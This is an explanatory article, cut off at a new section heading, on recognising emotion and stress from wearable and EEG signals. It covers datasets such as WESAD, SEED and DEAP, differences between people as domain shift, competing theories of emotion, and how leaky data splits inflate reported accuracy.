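# Generalising emotion and stress recognition to new people: domain adaptation, multi-task learning and personalisation

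## What affect recognition measures and why a new person is a problem

Affect recognition is the use of computers to infer a person's affect, meaning their emotions, moods and stress, from signs that a device can record, such as sweat, heartbeat timing, electrical activity at the scalp, face, voice and phone use. It belongs to affective computing, the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that respond to human feeling. *Emotion and Stress Recognition Related Sensors and Machine Learning Technologies* (Kyamakya, Al-Machot and colleagues, 2021) mentions driver assistance and patient monitoring among its uses. Smartwatches also commonly give their owners a stress reading, and Leiden University, in *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025), estimates that about 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024.

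Some researchers describe affect with categories such as joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Others place it on scales, usually valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Schreiber, Cinar and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data*, point out that categories leave out intensity and may not match across cultures. They place stress at high arousal and low valence. A watch that measures only high arousal therefore can't identify stress, because happy excitement also raises arousal.

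Affect recognition systems usually lose accuracy on people whose data they were not trained on, whichever description of affect they use.

### A stress detector from sensor to output

Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection*, built a stress detector and published the recordings they used, which other groups have since reused. They recruited 17 graduate students at a research centre and kept 15 after sensor faults spoiled two recordings. Twelve of the 15 were men, and the mean age was 27.5.

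Each participant wore a chest belt and an Empatica E4 wristband. The belt recorded the heart's electrical activity, skin conductance, muscle tension, breathing, temperature and movement 700 times a second. The wristband recorded blood flow, skin conductance, temperature and movement at much lower rates. In a session of about two hours, the participant read magazines for 20 minutes (the baseline), watched eleven funny clips lasting six and a half minutes in all, and took the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way of causing stress in a laboratory. In this study, the test consisted of a five-minute speech about one's own strengths and weaknesses to three people presented as human-resources specialists, followed by counting down from 2023 in steps of 17 and starting again after every mistake.

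Software then cut the body signals into 60-second windows, each starting a quarter of a second after the previous one. This produced about 133,000 windows, but that count overstates how much data there is, because neighbouring windows share almost all their data and the windows come from only 15 people.

The next step is to summarise each window as numbers called features. They include the mean heart rate and its spread, the mean and slope of skin conductance, the count of brief sweat responses, and the ratio of breathing in to breathing out. Each window also needs a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Schmidt and colleagues labelled each window by the part of the session it came from, so a minute of the speech counts as stress even if the speaker felt calm.

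The labelled features go to a classifier. The group compared five standard classifiers, and linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of features that best separates the classes, did best at telling stress from everything else. To test it, they trained on 14 people, tested on the fifteenth, and repeated this until each person had been the test subject once. A later section compares this leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) test with other designs.

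Accuracy at telling stress from non-stress reached 93% with the chest sensors and 88% with the wristband. A program that always answered "not stressed" would have scored 70%. With baseline, stress and amusement as separate classes, the best accuracy was 80%, and about two thirds of the errors were confusions between baseline and amusement. Breathing was the strongest single signal, but participants were talking during the stress test and silent during the rest, so the classifier may partly have learned to detect speech. With the body signals from both devices, accuracy on stress against non-stress ranged from 82% for one participant to 100% for another.

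A consumer product must also decide which of its guesses to show the wearer. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google does this in Body Response, the detector in its Fitbit Sense 2 watch. Every minute, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features turned into a probability) estimates the probability of stress from the last 31 minutes of data. After testing what users preferred, the team raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.72. In their laboratory data, this reduced the share of calm minutes wrongly flagged from 29% to 10%, but it also reduced the share of stress minutes caught from 75% to 42%. The software then drops any alert shorter than three minutes and joins events less than five minutes apart. The alerts therefore depend on how much people dislike false alarms as well as on their physiology.

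### The signals

Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating. The sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, controls the sweat glands. The average level of the signal is related to arousal. The signal has a slowly drifting baseline with short responses on top, and most feature lists treat the two separately. Heat, exercise, hand-washing and a loose strap can all produce the same rise in the signal as arousal. Body Response has filters for exercise, water and loose wear.

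Heart signals come from electrodes (electrocardiography, ECG) or from a light that tracks blood flow under the skin (photoplethysmography, PPG), the method watches use. Both give heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between beats. In the Body Response laboratory sessions, heart rate rose and HRV fell on average once a stress response began, though individual recordings varied a great deal. Movement disrupts PPG readings. Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues sent their volunteers home with the watch and could not reliably measure HRV in 38.9% of minutes, or heart rate in 9.8%.

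Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers usually split the signal into frequency bands, from delta (1–3 cycles a second) to gamma (31–50). Zheng, Zhu and Lu (2016), in *Identifying Stable Patterns over Time for Emotion Recognition from EEG*, used a feature that recurs throughout this literature, differential entropy. For a signal with a normal distribution and variance σ² it is

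h = ½ log(2πeσ²),

which for a window of fixed length amounts to the logarithm of the power in that band. With 62 electrodes and five bands, one second of EEG becomes 310 numbers.

Cameras and microphones capture expression, which people can partly control. Zheng and colleagues give the example of someone who smiles while in a bad mood, a common argument for using body signals instead. Schmidt and colleagues add that constant audio or video recording intrudes on privacy. Phones can record location, movement and communication more cheaply, but these data are only indirectly linked to feelings. In 2025 Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, noted that researchers had used location and movement data as signs of social contact with little explicit validation.

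### What a label records

A classifier learns to reproduce its labels, so what its accuracy means depends on where the labels come from. In *FEEL*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gathered 19 public datasets with EDA and PPG recordings. They classified ten as labelled from participants' own reports, eight from the stimulus or task, and one from expert annotation.

A stimulus label records what the experimenters did to the person. Its timing is exact and it requires no effort from the participant, but it does not show whether the stimulus had the intended effect. In WESAD, the questionnaires showed a pronounced effect from the stress test but only a small one from the funny clips, which probably explains some of the classifier's trouble with amusement.

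Self-reports depend on what people notice in themselves and how they translate it into a number, which researchers then convert into a class. In the Body Response study, volunteers rated their stress from 1 to 5 several times a day. The team counted 3 and above as stress, so someone who rates an ordinary day as 3 is labelled stressed.

An expert label records what an observer can make out in a recording. Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues labelled their stress-test data by hand, marking the minutes that looked like the start of a bodily stress response, including some in the rest period. They also trained a model on the usual labels, which count all of the preparation, speech and arithmetic as stress. That model had a higher balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on stressed and calm minutes), at 0.79 against 0.73. They still kept the hand-marked labels, because the higher-scoring model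 had mostly learned that signal levels differ between the stress and calm parts of the session. However, the hand-marked labels also have a weakness, since they come from the same signals that the classifier receives as input.

Different measures of the same state can disagree. Siepe and colleagues had 781 students in the Netherlands wear a Garmin watch for three months and answer up to four short surveys a day. The watch's sleep measurements agreed well with the students' own reports, but for stress, most students showed a very weak association or none. Siepe and colleagues do not conclude that either measure is simply wrong. Stress is both a bodily response and a feeling, and the two need not change together. Zheng and colleagues go further and argue that the true label of an emotion is unobtainable even in theory. An accuracy of 90% therefore measures agreement with a chosen substitute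 for the true label.

### SEED and DEAP

Two EEG datasets appear beside WESAD in much of the work on new people, and they differ in exactly this matter of labels.

SEED comes from BCMI, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Fifteen students, seven men and eight women with a mean age of 23, watched 15 clips from Chinese films while a 62-electrode cap recorded their EEG. Each clip lasted about four minutes. Five were meant to be positive, five neutral and five negative, and 20 other viewers had rated the candidate clips beforehand. Participants filled in a questionnaire after every clip, but the data files label each trial −1, 0 or +1 according to the clip's intended emotion rather than the participant's answers, as BCMI's *Stimuli and Experiment* explains. Each student came back twice, at intervals of a week or more, so researchers can also use SEED to test a model on the same person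 on another day. *EEG based Emotion Recognition* (2022), a review, treats changes in a person's EEG over time as a separate type of shift. By December 2023, the laboratory had received more than 5,800 applications to use the SEED family of datasets, according to BCMI's *SEED Dataset*. A more recent dataset in the family, described in BCMI's *SEED-VII*, adds a score from 0 to 1 for how well each clip evoked its target emotion in the viewer.

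The emotion labels in *DEAP* (Koelstra, Mühl and colleagues, 2012) are the participants' own ratings. Thirty-two people aged 19 to 37 watched 40 one-minute excerpts from music videos while the researchers recorded 32 channels of EEG along with skin conductance, blood flow, breathing, temperature and muscle activity. After each video, participants rated it for valence, arousal, dominance (the feeling of being in control) and liking on scales from 1 to 9. For classification, the researchers split each scale in the middle, so ratings of 4.9 and 5.1 fall into opposite classes. People used the scales differently. On average, 59% of a participant's videos fell into the high-arousal class, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across participants.

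Koelstra and colleagues also correlated brain activity with the ratings. Averaged over participants, the correlations seldom exceeded 0.1 in either direction, but large individual correlations had cancelled out. At one electrode near the left temple, gamma power rose with valence in one participant (a correlation of 0.51) and fell with it in another (−0.33). They gave these differences as their reason for training a separate classifier for each participant.

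### A person as a domain

Machine-learning researchers use the word domain for a source of data with its own distribution. A device or a dataset can be a domain, and so can one person. If x stands for the features of a window and y for its label, person i has the joint distribution

P_i(x, y) = P_i(x) · P_i(y | x).

The people in the training set are the source domains, and the new user is the target domain. Any difference between their distributions is domain shift. The shift can be in P_i(x), when the new user's readings fall in a range that was rare in training, or in P_i(y | x), when the same readings correspond to a different state than they did in training.

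Resting heart rate varies more between people than it does from day to day in one person. *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate and its associations* (Quer, Gouda and colleagues, 2020) analysed the wristband records of 92,457 American adults. Average resting rates ranged from 40 to 109 beats a minute across individuals, and 95% of men fell between 50 and 80. One person's resting rate varied from day to day with a standard deviation of only about 3 beats. Suppose two healthy men have resting rates of 55 and 75, and a job interview adds 20 beats to each. The first man's heart rate during the interview is then 75, the same as the second man's at rest. A model that receives only that number must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them whatever cutoff it uses.

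Subtracting each man's own resting rate solves this toy case, but that rate has to be known first, and it is hard to estimate from other traits. Sex, age, body mass index and sleep together accounted for no more than 10% of the variation between people in Quer and colleagues' data. Subtraction also works only if both hearts speed up by the same amount. If the second man's heart hardly reacts and his palms sweat instead, the correction doesn't help the model. Brain signals also differ between people. Kyamakya and colleagues report a comparison across three public EEG collections in which the person influenced the signal substantially more than the emotion did.

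A generalised model is applied to everyone without change, like the WESAD classifier when it is tested on its fifteenth participant. A personalised model is fitted, wholly or partly, to one person. DEAP's classifiers are the extreme case. Each was trained on 39 of one viewer's videos and tested on the fortieth, so they are of no use to anyone who has not first watched and rated a set of videos. Body Response lies between the two. All its users share the same weights, but the model receives each signal twice, once as measured and once rescaled by the user's own mean and standard deviation. In the study, that mean and standard deviation came from a week of wear, so they are not available for someone who has just put on the watch.

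## Why people differ in expression and physiology

The two men with resting heart rates of 55 and 75 differ only in that baseline. Real people also differ in how strongly their bodies react, how they interpret an event, how their faces and voices are built, and what their culture teaches them to show. Psychologists disagree about whether people share a common pattern for each emotion despite these differences, and the answer limits how well any model can generalise from one person to another.

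### Resting levels and reactivity

Psychophysiologists separate a person's resting level from their reactivity, the change from rest when something happens. Resting heart rate variability (HRV) tends to fall with age. In *What Is behind Changes in Resting Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability?*, Altini and Plews (2021) found a correlation of −0.35 between age and HRV among 28,175 people, so age alone accounts for about 12% of the variation. The effect of age on reactivity is less clear. The review *Interoception in Old Age* cites studies in which older adults reacted to emotional material less than younger adults, more than them, and about the same.

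Emotional and bodily reactions can also change differently with age. Koffer and Kamarck (2019), in *Longitudinal Evidence for Discrepant Changes in Negative Affect Reactivity and Blood Pressure*, gave 232 adults aged 50 to 70 blood-pressure monitors and electronic diaries, and did so again six years later. The second time, participants' blood pressure reacted more strongly to demanding tasks, while their negative feelings reacted as before.

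Fitness lowers the resting heart rate, but studies disagree about whether it also reduces the response to stress. In *Regular exercise is associated with emotional resilience to acute stress* (Childs and de Wit, 2014), 111 adults took the Trier test, the speech-and-arithmetic task also used in WESAD. Those who exercised at least weekly had lower resting heart rates, but their cardiovascular response to the test was no different. *Endurance- and Resistance-Trained Men Exhibit Lower Cardiovascular Responses to Psychosocial Stress* (Gröpel, Urner and colleagues, 2018) compared 22 trained men with 12 untrained men and found lower heart rates in the trained group. *Fitter Women Did Not Have Attenuated Hemodynamic Responses to Psychological Stress* reports no such reduction in women.

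Medication also affects physiology, but research samples tend to leave out people who take it. Beta-blockers slow the heart and dampen its response to stress. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues, 2022) included only people who took no beta-blockers, stimulants or psychiatric drugs. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (Hoemann, Khan and colleagues, 2020) excluded anyone taking medication for anxiety, insomnia, high blood pressure or several other conditions. Many people who might want a stress monitor take one of these drugs.

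Some people's skin conductance barely responds. In *Emotion anticipation and processing in depression*, responses stayed at or below 0.01 microsiemens in more than half of the trials for 31 of 44 healthy volunteers and 19 of 41 patients. *Neural Control of Autonomic Arousal During Threat Anticipation* reports nine non-responders among 69 young adults. The number of non-responders depends on how they are defined. *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions* found that studies of learned fear set the minimum response between 0.01 and 0.05 microsiemens and excluded between 0% and 14% of their participants as non-responders. Excluding these people makes a model's test easier than real use, where they are included.

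Some measured differences between people are not stable traits. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond classical metrics* that when a measure is unreliable, the differences it shows between people are largely random fluctuation. One short calibration session may therefore reflect a person's state that day more than their stable traits.

### Appraisal, faces, voices and culture

The same event can produce different emotions because people interpret it differently. Psychologists call this interpretation appraisal. Siemer, Mauss and Gross (2007) put all their participants through the same standardised laboratory situation. The participants reported a variety of emotions, and their appraisals predicted how intense each emotion was. A dataset that takes its labels from the stimulus would give all of them the same label.

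Facial anatomy varies between people. For their 2008 paper *Selection for Universal Facial Emotion*, Waller, Cray and Burrows dissected 18 cadavers and found that some facial muscles were absent in some people, or much larger on one side. The muscles needed for the standard expressions of basic emotions were present in all 18. Anatomy therefore seems to affect how an expression looks more than whether a person can make it. For example, a classifier can mislabel a naturally low brow as a frown if it has no neutral picture of that person for comparison.

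Expressive habits vary with culture and setting. McDuff, Girard and el Kaliouby (2017) studied webcam recordings of 740,984 people in 12 countries watching television advertisements. People from more individualist countries furrowed their brows more. They were also more expressive than people from more collectivist countries when filmed in market-research facilities, but less expressive when filmed at home. Women smiled more than men and furrowed their brows less. A model that learned what a neutral face means in one country and setting can be wrong in another.

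People's voices differ physically, regardless of emotion. Men typically speak at around 120 cycles a second and women at around 210, so a man whose pitch rises in anger may still speak at a lower pitch than a calm woman. Culture adds a smaller difference. Laukka and Elfenbein's 2021 meta-analysis combined 37 studies in which listeners judged emotion in voices from other cultures. Listeners did better than chance across cultures and better still within their own, and their accuracy fell as the cultural distance grew.

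### Two large searches for bodily patterns

The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, the sweat glands and other organs without conscious effort. If each emotion produced its own autonomic pattern, a model could learn the pattern from some people and recognise it in others. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, looked for such patterns in 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions in healthy adults. They drew 739 effect sizes from studies with 8,443 participants. Each effect size measured the change in a signal from baseline, in standard deviations.

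| Emotion induced | Heart rate | Breathing rate | Skin conductance responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 1.47 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | too few studies | 0.48 |
| Neutral | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.15 |

Of the 35 combinations of emotion and physiological signal with enough data, 22 showed a reliable change. But no average change was unique to one emotion, and the same emotion produced different changes in different studies. In 16 of the 35 combinations, genuine differences between studies accounted for at least 30% of the variation. The method of inducing emotion, study quality and sample make-up each explained at most 5% of the variance.

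Sample type mattered in some cases. In fear studies, heart rate rose substantially in community volunteers but hardly changed in students. This is a concern for emotion and stress recognition because its best-known datasets, such as WESAD and SEED, consist of students.

Siegel and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the emotion from all the signals together, and it was right 31.5% of the time across six classes. About 31% of the study samples in their database were for anger, so always answering "anger" would have done roughly as well. But each case was a study's average, and the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values because few studies measured every signal. The test therefore provides little evidence about what a classifier could find in one person's complete recording.

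Hoemann and colleagues did collect such recordings. In their study, 52 people wore heart sensors for eight hours a day over about 14 days, and 46 provided enough clean data to analyse. Whenever the time between heartbeats changed sharply and the wearer had not recently moved, a phone prompted the wearer to rate valence and arousal and to describe the feeling in their own words. The researchers then computed how six cardiovascular measures, such as the volume of blood pumped per beat, changed from the 30 seconds before the trigger to the 30 seconds after.

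A clustering algorithm, which groups similar events without using labels, analysed each person's data separately and found 219 clusters in all, between three and eight per person. On average, one emotion word appeared in two of a person's clusters, and each cluster contained many words. Valence ratings differed reliably between clusters in two of the 46 people and arousal ratings in four, about as many as chance would produce. The clusters differed more clearly in posture.

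Forty-four bodily patterns appeared at least twice across participants and covered 66% of the clusters. The most common went with "happy", "calm", "annoyed" and "bored". People evidently share some patterns of cardiac change but do not attach the same feelings to them.

The study has limits that bias it towards its conclusion. It did not measure skin conductance, and its participants were 18 to 36 years old and often sitting in class. It also relied on clustering, which finds the largest differences in the data, and these may not be related to emotion. A classifier trained on a person's own labels might have found a small but useful signal that the clusters missed.

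### The classical and constructed views

In the classical view of emotion, each category, such as anger, has a characteristic bodily pattern, or fingerprint. Variation between instances is, in this view, noise around the pattern, caused by measurement error, differences between nervous systems, attempts to control the emotion, or laboratory stimuli too weak to evoke the pattern.

Its supporters can point to Kreibig's review of 134 studies. Most of the anger studies found changes in the same direction, including a faster heart rate and lower HRV, according to the summary in *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig went by the most common result without weighting studies by size. Their own table also shows that fear raises heart rate about as much as anger does, so a consistent change in heart rate does not distinguish the two.

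Pasquini and colleagues offer stronger evidence. They argue that emotions last seconds, and that averaging a signal over a whole film clip erases them. They showed 45 older adults five clips of about 90 seconds, chosen to elicit awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love, and recorded eight signals second by second. After rescaling each person's signals, they reduced them to five combined measures, averaged these across people and clustered the result into five states. Each clip had a dominant state, which filled 100% of the awe clip, 92% of the sadness clip and 67% of the disgust clip. Adding the clips' brightness, contrast and sound to the analysis did not change the states.

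Those figures describe the group average, but a model for a new user has to work with individual responses. Individual viewers spent 43% of the awe clip in the state associated with it, 30% of the sadness clip, and only 24% of the nurturant love clip, where equal time in all five states would give 20%. Each emotion also had only one clip, so the states may partly reflect the clips rather than the emotions. Pasquini and colleagues think it unlikely that they found the fingerprint of any emotion.

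The constructed view, which Barrett has developed most fully, treats an emotion category as a population of varied instances that people group together for a purpose. On this view, the body prepares for whatever action the situation requires. An angry person may shout or brood silently, and these actions need different amounts of energy, so variation in physiology is part of the emotion. This view predicts the results of Siegel and colleagues and of Hoemann and colleagues, and Barrett is an author of both papers.

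According to the theory of constructed emotion, a classifier can succeed without finding a pattern that every instance of an emotion shares. Its pattern for anger summarises many instances and need not occur in any of them, just as no American family has the average 3.13 members. Siegel and colleagues add that two experiments with the same music and films each found patterns that separated emotions, but the two sets of patterns did not match. Supporters of the classical view can answer that the laboratory studies in the meta-analysis used weak stimuli and averaged signals. They can't easily say the same of Hoemann's everyday recordings, though most of the moments she sampled were probably mild.

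The two views lead to different modelling choices. If people share a pattern under personal noise, removing each person's noise should expose it. If they don't, aligning people's data cannot help a model recognise anger. Even a single person would not be one stable domain, because the link between signal and feeling changes with the situation, so the model would also need information about the situation.

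Data from both camps show a general arousal response. In the table above, skin conductance responses rose for every emotion and much less for the neutral state, and in Pasquini's study breathing was faster and shallower during all five clips than at rest. Telling specific emotions apart looks harder. According to *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults*, a meta-analysis by Behnke and colleagues found that positive emotions produce weak and highly variable changes that do not distinguish them from one another.

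### The same dispute over faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, examined whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel each of six emotions, and whether they make it only then. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the review concluded that expressions vary substantially between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation, and that a scowl often means something other than anger.

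Cowen, Sauter and colleagues replied in the same journal issue that the review had tested too narrow a theory. They argued that people express dozens of emotions, often blended, through the face, body and voice together, so six textbook faces are a poor test of how much people's expressions reveal about their emotions. In 2021, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to track 16 facial expressions in six million videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or sporting events, and these associations were 70% the same across 12 regions.

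The best recent evidence for shared expression comes from a neural network that labelled facial expressions in videos. It concerns the contexts in which expressions occur, not feelings, because nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The network also learned its expression labels from English-speaking raters in India. A meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, published the same year, covered studies that measured both emotion and facial expression. The full predicted expression accompanied the emotion at an average rate of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.23 when partial expressions were included.

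Smiles can be more common at weddings all over the world even though one person's smile, or lack of one, is weak evidence of that person's mood. A model that classifies one new face at a time has to rely on this weak evidence.

### Self-reported stress and the heart

Stress should be easier to detect than anger or awe, because it involves strong arousal. *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life* (Vaessen, Rintala et al., 2021) reviewed 36 studies that recorded both self-reported stress and cardiovascular activity several times a day in ordinary surroundings. Of 135 analyses, 35% found a link in the expected direction, including marginally significant results. Links appeared most consistently when studies asked directly about feeling stressed or about tense, angry moods, and when they measured heart rate variability by its frequency components.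 Only two studies of skin conductance qualified, too few to review.

Small studies can miss a real link, so the 35% of results that were significant does not show how strong the link is. Still, laboratory findings are similar. Vaessen and colleagues cite a review in which only 25% of studies of a standard stress test found an association between reported stress and cardiovascular measures. They also cite experiments in which suppressing the autonomic nervous system left people's reports of stress unchanged. Csigai, Sparrow and colleagues (2026), in *Resting HRV predicts cardiac vagal control during stress, not psychological distress*, found that resting heart rate variability predicted how the body responded to stress but not how distressed people felt.

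The links that do exist between physiology and feeling vary between people. *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* reports that skin conductance predicted how aroused participants felt, more strongly in negative states, while heart rate predicted valence and not arousal. Pupil size predicted arousal mainly in positive states, but in negative states for some participants. A model can therefore read heart signals correctly and still not match what the wearer reports feeling, as mostly happened with the smartwatches in the Dutch student study.

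### Three kinds of shift

For a model, all of these differences are changes in the joint distribution of features x and labels y between the people in the training data, S, and the new person, T. That distribution can also start from how often each state occurs:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

In signal shift, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift, the new person's readings fall in a different range but mean the same thing:

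P_S(x) ≠ P_T(x), while P_S(y | x) = P_T(y | x).

Suppose a model's input x is the rise in heart rate above rest. In the training data, 80% of time windows show a rise of less than 10 beats per minute, 15% a rise of 10 to 20, and 5% a larger one. The model errs on 5%, 10% and 30% of windows in these bands, doing worst on large rises because it had few examples of them. Its overall error is 0.80 × 5% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 7%. A new user whose heart rate rises more readily has 40%, 30% and 30% of windows in the same bands. The error doubles to 14%, although a given rise means the same for this user as for the people in the training data.

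In label shift, the states occur at different rates, but each state still produces the same signals:

P_S(y) ≠ P_T(y), while P_S(x | y) = P_T(x | y).

Laboratory data contain far more negative emotion than daily life does. Maes, Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The variability of emotions, physical complaints, intention, and self-efficacy*, prompted 64 older adults six times a day for a week. On a scale from 1 to 7, anxiousness averaged 1.2 and cheerfulness 4.5. In WESAD, 30% of the windows were stress. Take a detector that catches 80% of stressed windows and wrongly flags 10% of calm ones. If a share π of windows is stressed, the share of its alerts that are correct is

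0.8π / (0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)).

When 30% of windows are stressed (π = 0.30), 77% of alerts are correct. For a user who is stressed in 5% of windows, only 30% are correct. Overall accuracy still rises from 87% to 89.5%, because calm windows are easier to classify, so reporting accuracy alone would hide the problem.

In concept shift, the same reading means something different:

P_S(y | x) ≠ P_T(y | x).

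In DEAP, gamma power rose with valence in some viewers and fell in others. In a simplified example, two such viewers, Anna and Ben, each have high gamma power in half of their windows. Anna feels good in 75% of her high-gamma windows and 25% of the others, and for Ben the percentages are reversed. A model that learned from Anna is right 75% of the time on her but 25% of the time on Ben, which is worse than chance.

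The kind of shift also depends on the features. The two men with different resting heart rates show concept shift if x is the raw heart rate, and no shift if x is the rise above each man's resting rate. Changing the features this way would not help someone whose skin conductance stays flat, because a flat signal has no information to rescale.

Unlabelled recordings from a new person can reveal signal shift directly, because comparing P_S(x) with P_T(x) requires no labels. They can reveal label shift only under an assumption about the detector's error rates. If it still catches 80% of stressed windows and flags 10% of calm ones, then the share of windows it flags, q, gives the rate of stress as π = (q − 0.1) / 0.7. A user with alerts in 13.5% of windows would then be stressed in 5% of them. But a user who is never stressed and climbs many stairs could have the same 13.5% through extra false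 alarms, and the unlabelled data could not distinguish the two cases.

Unlabelled data alone cannot reveal concept shift. A change in P(x) sometimes accompanies the shift and hints at it, but Anna and Ben have identical signals and each feels good exactly half of the time, so no length of unlabelled recording would tell them apart. Ten labelled windows usually would, since Anna's model should get seven or eight of them right for someone like her and two or three for someone like Ben.

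## What different tests of generalisation show

A published accuracy reflects the differences between people only if the model was tested on people it wasn't trained on, and many tests don't do this. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (Liu and Ning, 2026) reviews 22 studies that detect stress from skin conductance alone. On WESAD, accuracies ranged from 65.9% for a three-class model to 98.6% for a two-class one. The studies also differed in features, classifiers, window lengths and ways of testing, so these numbers can't show which method is best.

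How a model is tested can matter more than the method it uses. In *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested one neural network on WESAD's wristband skin conductance data. The network reached a macro-F1 of 0.997 when they randomly assigned windows to training and test sets, but 0.579 when they tested it on people absent from training.

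The F1 score for one class combines precision, the share of the model's "stress" answers that are right, with recall, the share of stress windows it finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

### What each test measures

A test is subject-dependent if the same person's data appear in both the training and test sets. Such tests still vary greatly in how much the test data differ from the training data.

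| Test | What the training data lack | Test person in training? | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of windows | Scattered windows | Yes | Filling gaps in recordings the model already has |
| Split by trial | Whole clips or tasks | Usually | The same person in the same session, with new material |
| Cross-session | A whole session | Yes | The same person on another day |
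| Leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) | One person | No | A new person in the same laboratory, with the same device and tasks |
| Cross-dataset | A whole dataset | No | New people with other devices, tasks and labels |

The right test depends on the product. The cross-session score matters most to a company that collects labelled data from each buyer, while a company whose watch has to work on the first day needs at least a leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) score.

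Tests with the same name can measure different kinds of generalisation. Participants in SEED watched the same 15 clips in all three sessions, so a cross-session test on SEED measures generalisation to another day but not to new clips. Its successors, SEED-IV and SEED-V, used different clips in each session.

According to *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025), leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) testing is the most common way to test EEG emotion models on new people. A variant holds out several people at once. Testing on one fixed person takes less computation but is unreliable. When Chai and colleagues compared two versions of their network this way, the version pretrained on other recordings scored 0.479 and the other scored 0.526. Under LOSO, the pretrained version scored higher, at 0.579 compared with 0.502.

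Cross-dataset tests are rare. Nearly all of the studies in Liu and Ning's review trained and tested each model on a single dataset. The FEEL benchmark includes 19 datasets, which makes wider tests possible, and a later section gives the results.

### Windows from the same recording

If researchers cut a recording into windows and shuffle them before splitting the data into training and test sets, neighbouring windows from the same minute end up in both sets.

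Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, measured how accuracy on DEAP changes when windows from the same trial appear in both the training and test sets. Their classifier gave each window the majority label of the five most similar training windows, and they trained and tested it on one viewer at a time. It separated high from low valence with about 53% accuracy when they left each one-minute trial whole, over 90% when they cut each trial into six windows, and nearly 100% when they cut it into 60. When they kept all windows from a trial together in either the training or the test set, accuracy stayed near 52% regardless of the number of windows.

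EEG recorded a few seconds apart looks alike because the electrode contact and the background state of the brain change slowly. All the windows in a DEAP trial also share one label. The five windows most similar to a given one therefore usually come from the same trial and have the correct label, whatever the viewer felt. Khan and colleagues judged that 58 of the 101 DEAP papers they reviewed had split their data in a way that allows this.

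Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, tested how much of such a score could arise without brain activity by putting EEG caps on ten watermelons. They recorded each for over an hour, cut the recording into trials as in DEAP and gave each trial one of four emotion-style labels. When the training and test sets both contained windows from every trial, a small neural network got 88.7% of the labels right. When each trial was used only for training or only for testing, it got 24.7%, and guessing would have given 25%. For recordings of people listening to speech, with the same meaningless labels, the corresponding figures were 74.4% and 25.3%.

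The problem is worse in a block design, where each class occupies one continuous stretch of recording. Researchers have debated this mainly in studies that use EEG to identify what kind of picture a person is viewing. In the disputed experiment, viewers saw 50 pictures of one category in a row, then 50 of the next, and a network classified their EEG into 40 categories with 82.9% accuracy. When critics repeated the experiment with the categories mixed, accuracy fell to the chance level of 2.5%.

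Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues defended the original result (*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, 2020). They accepted that slow drift can raise scores but called the main criticism overstated. Their models could not assign the blank-screen periods between blocks to the block before or after, which drift alone should have allowed. They also argued that showing pictures in rapid, mixed order tires viewers and weakens the brain's response to each one. Xu and colleagues answered that filtering out slow activity does not solve the problem, since Xu's group could decode the labels from any frequency band. The watermelon recordings show that drift is enough to produce a high score. They can't show that drift produced a particular human result, but splitting the data within blocks gives no way to rule it out.

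Poor splits can also change which method seems best. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* compared splits that respected the experiment's block structure with splits that did not, using data from 74 people doing memory tasks. Accuracy differed by up to 12.7 percentage points for one classifier and up to 30.4 for another.

Overlap only among the training windows causes no leakage, but it also affects the result. Liu and Ning describe a WESAD study in which increasing the step between windows from a quarter of a second to 30 seconds raised every classifier's F1 by more than 11 points. In Chai and colleagues' LOSO test, increasing the step from a quarter of a second to 15 seconds lowered the score of the network without pretraining by 13.5 points.

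### Recognising the person or the film

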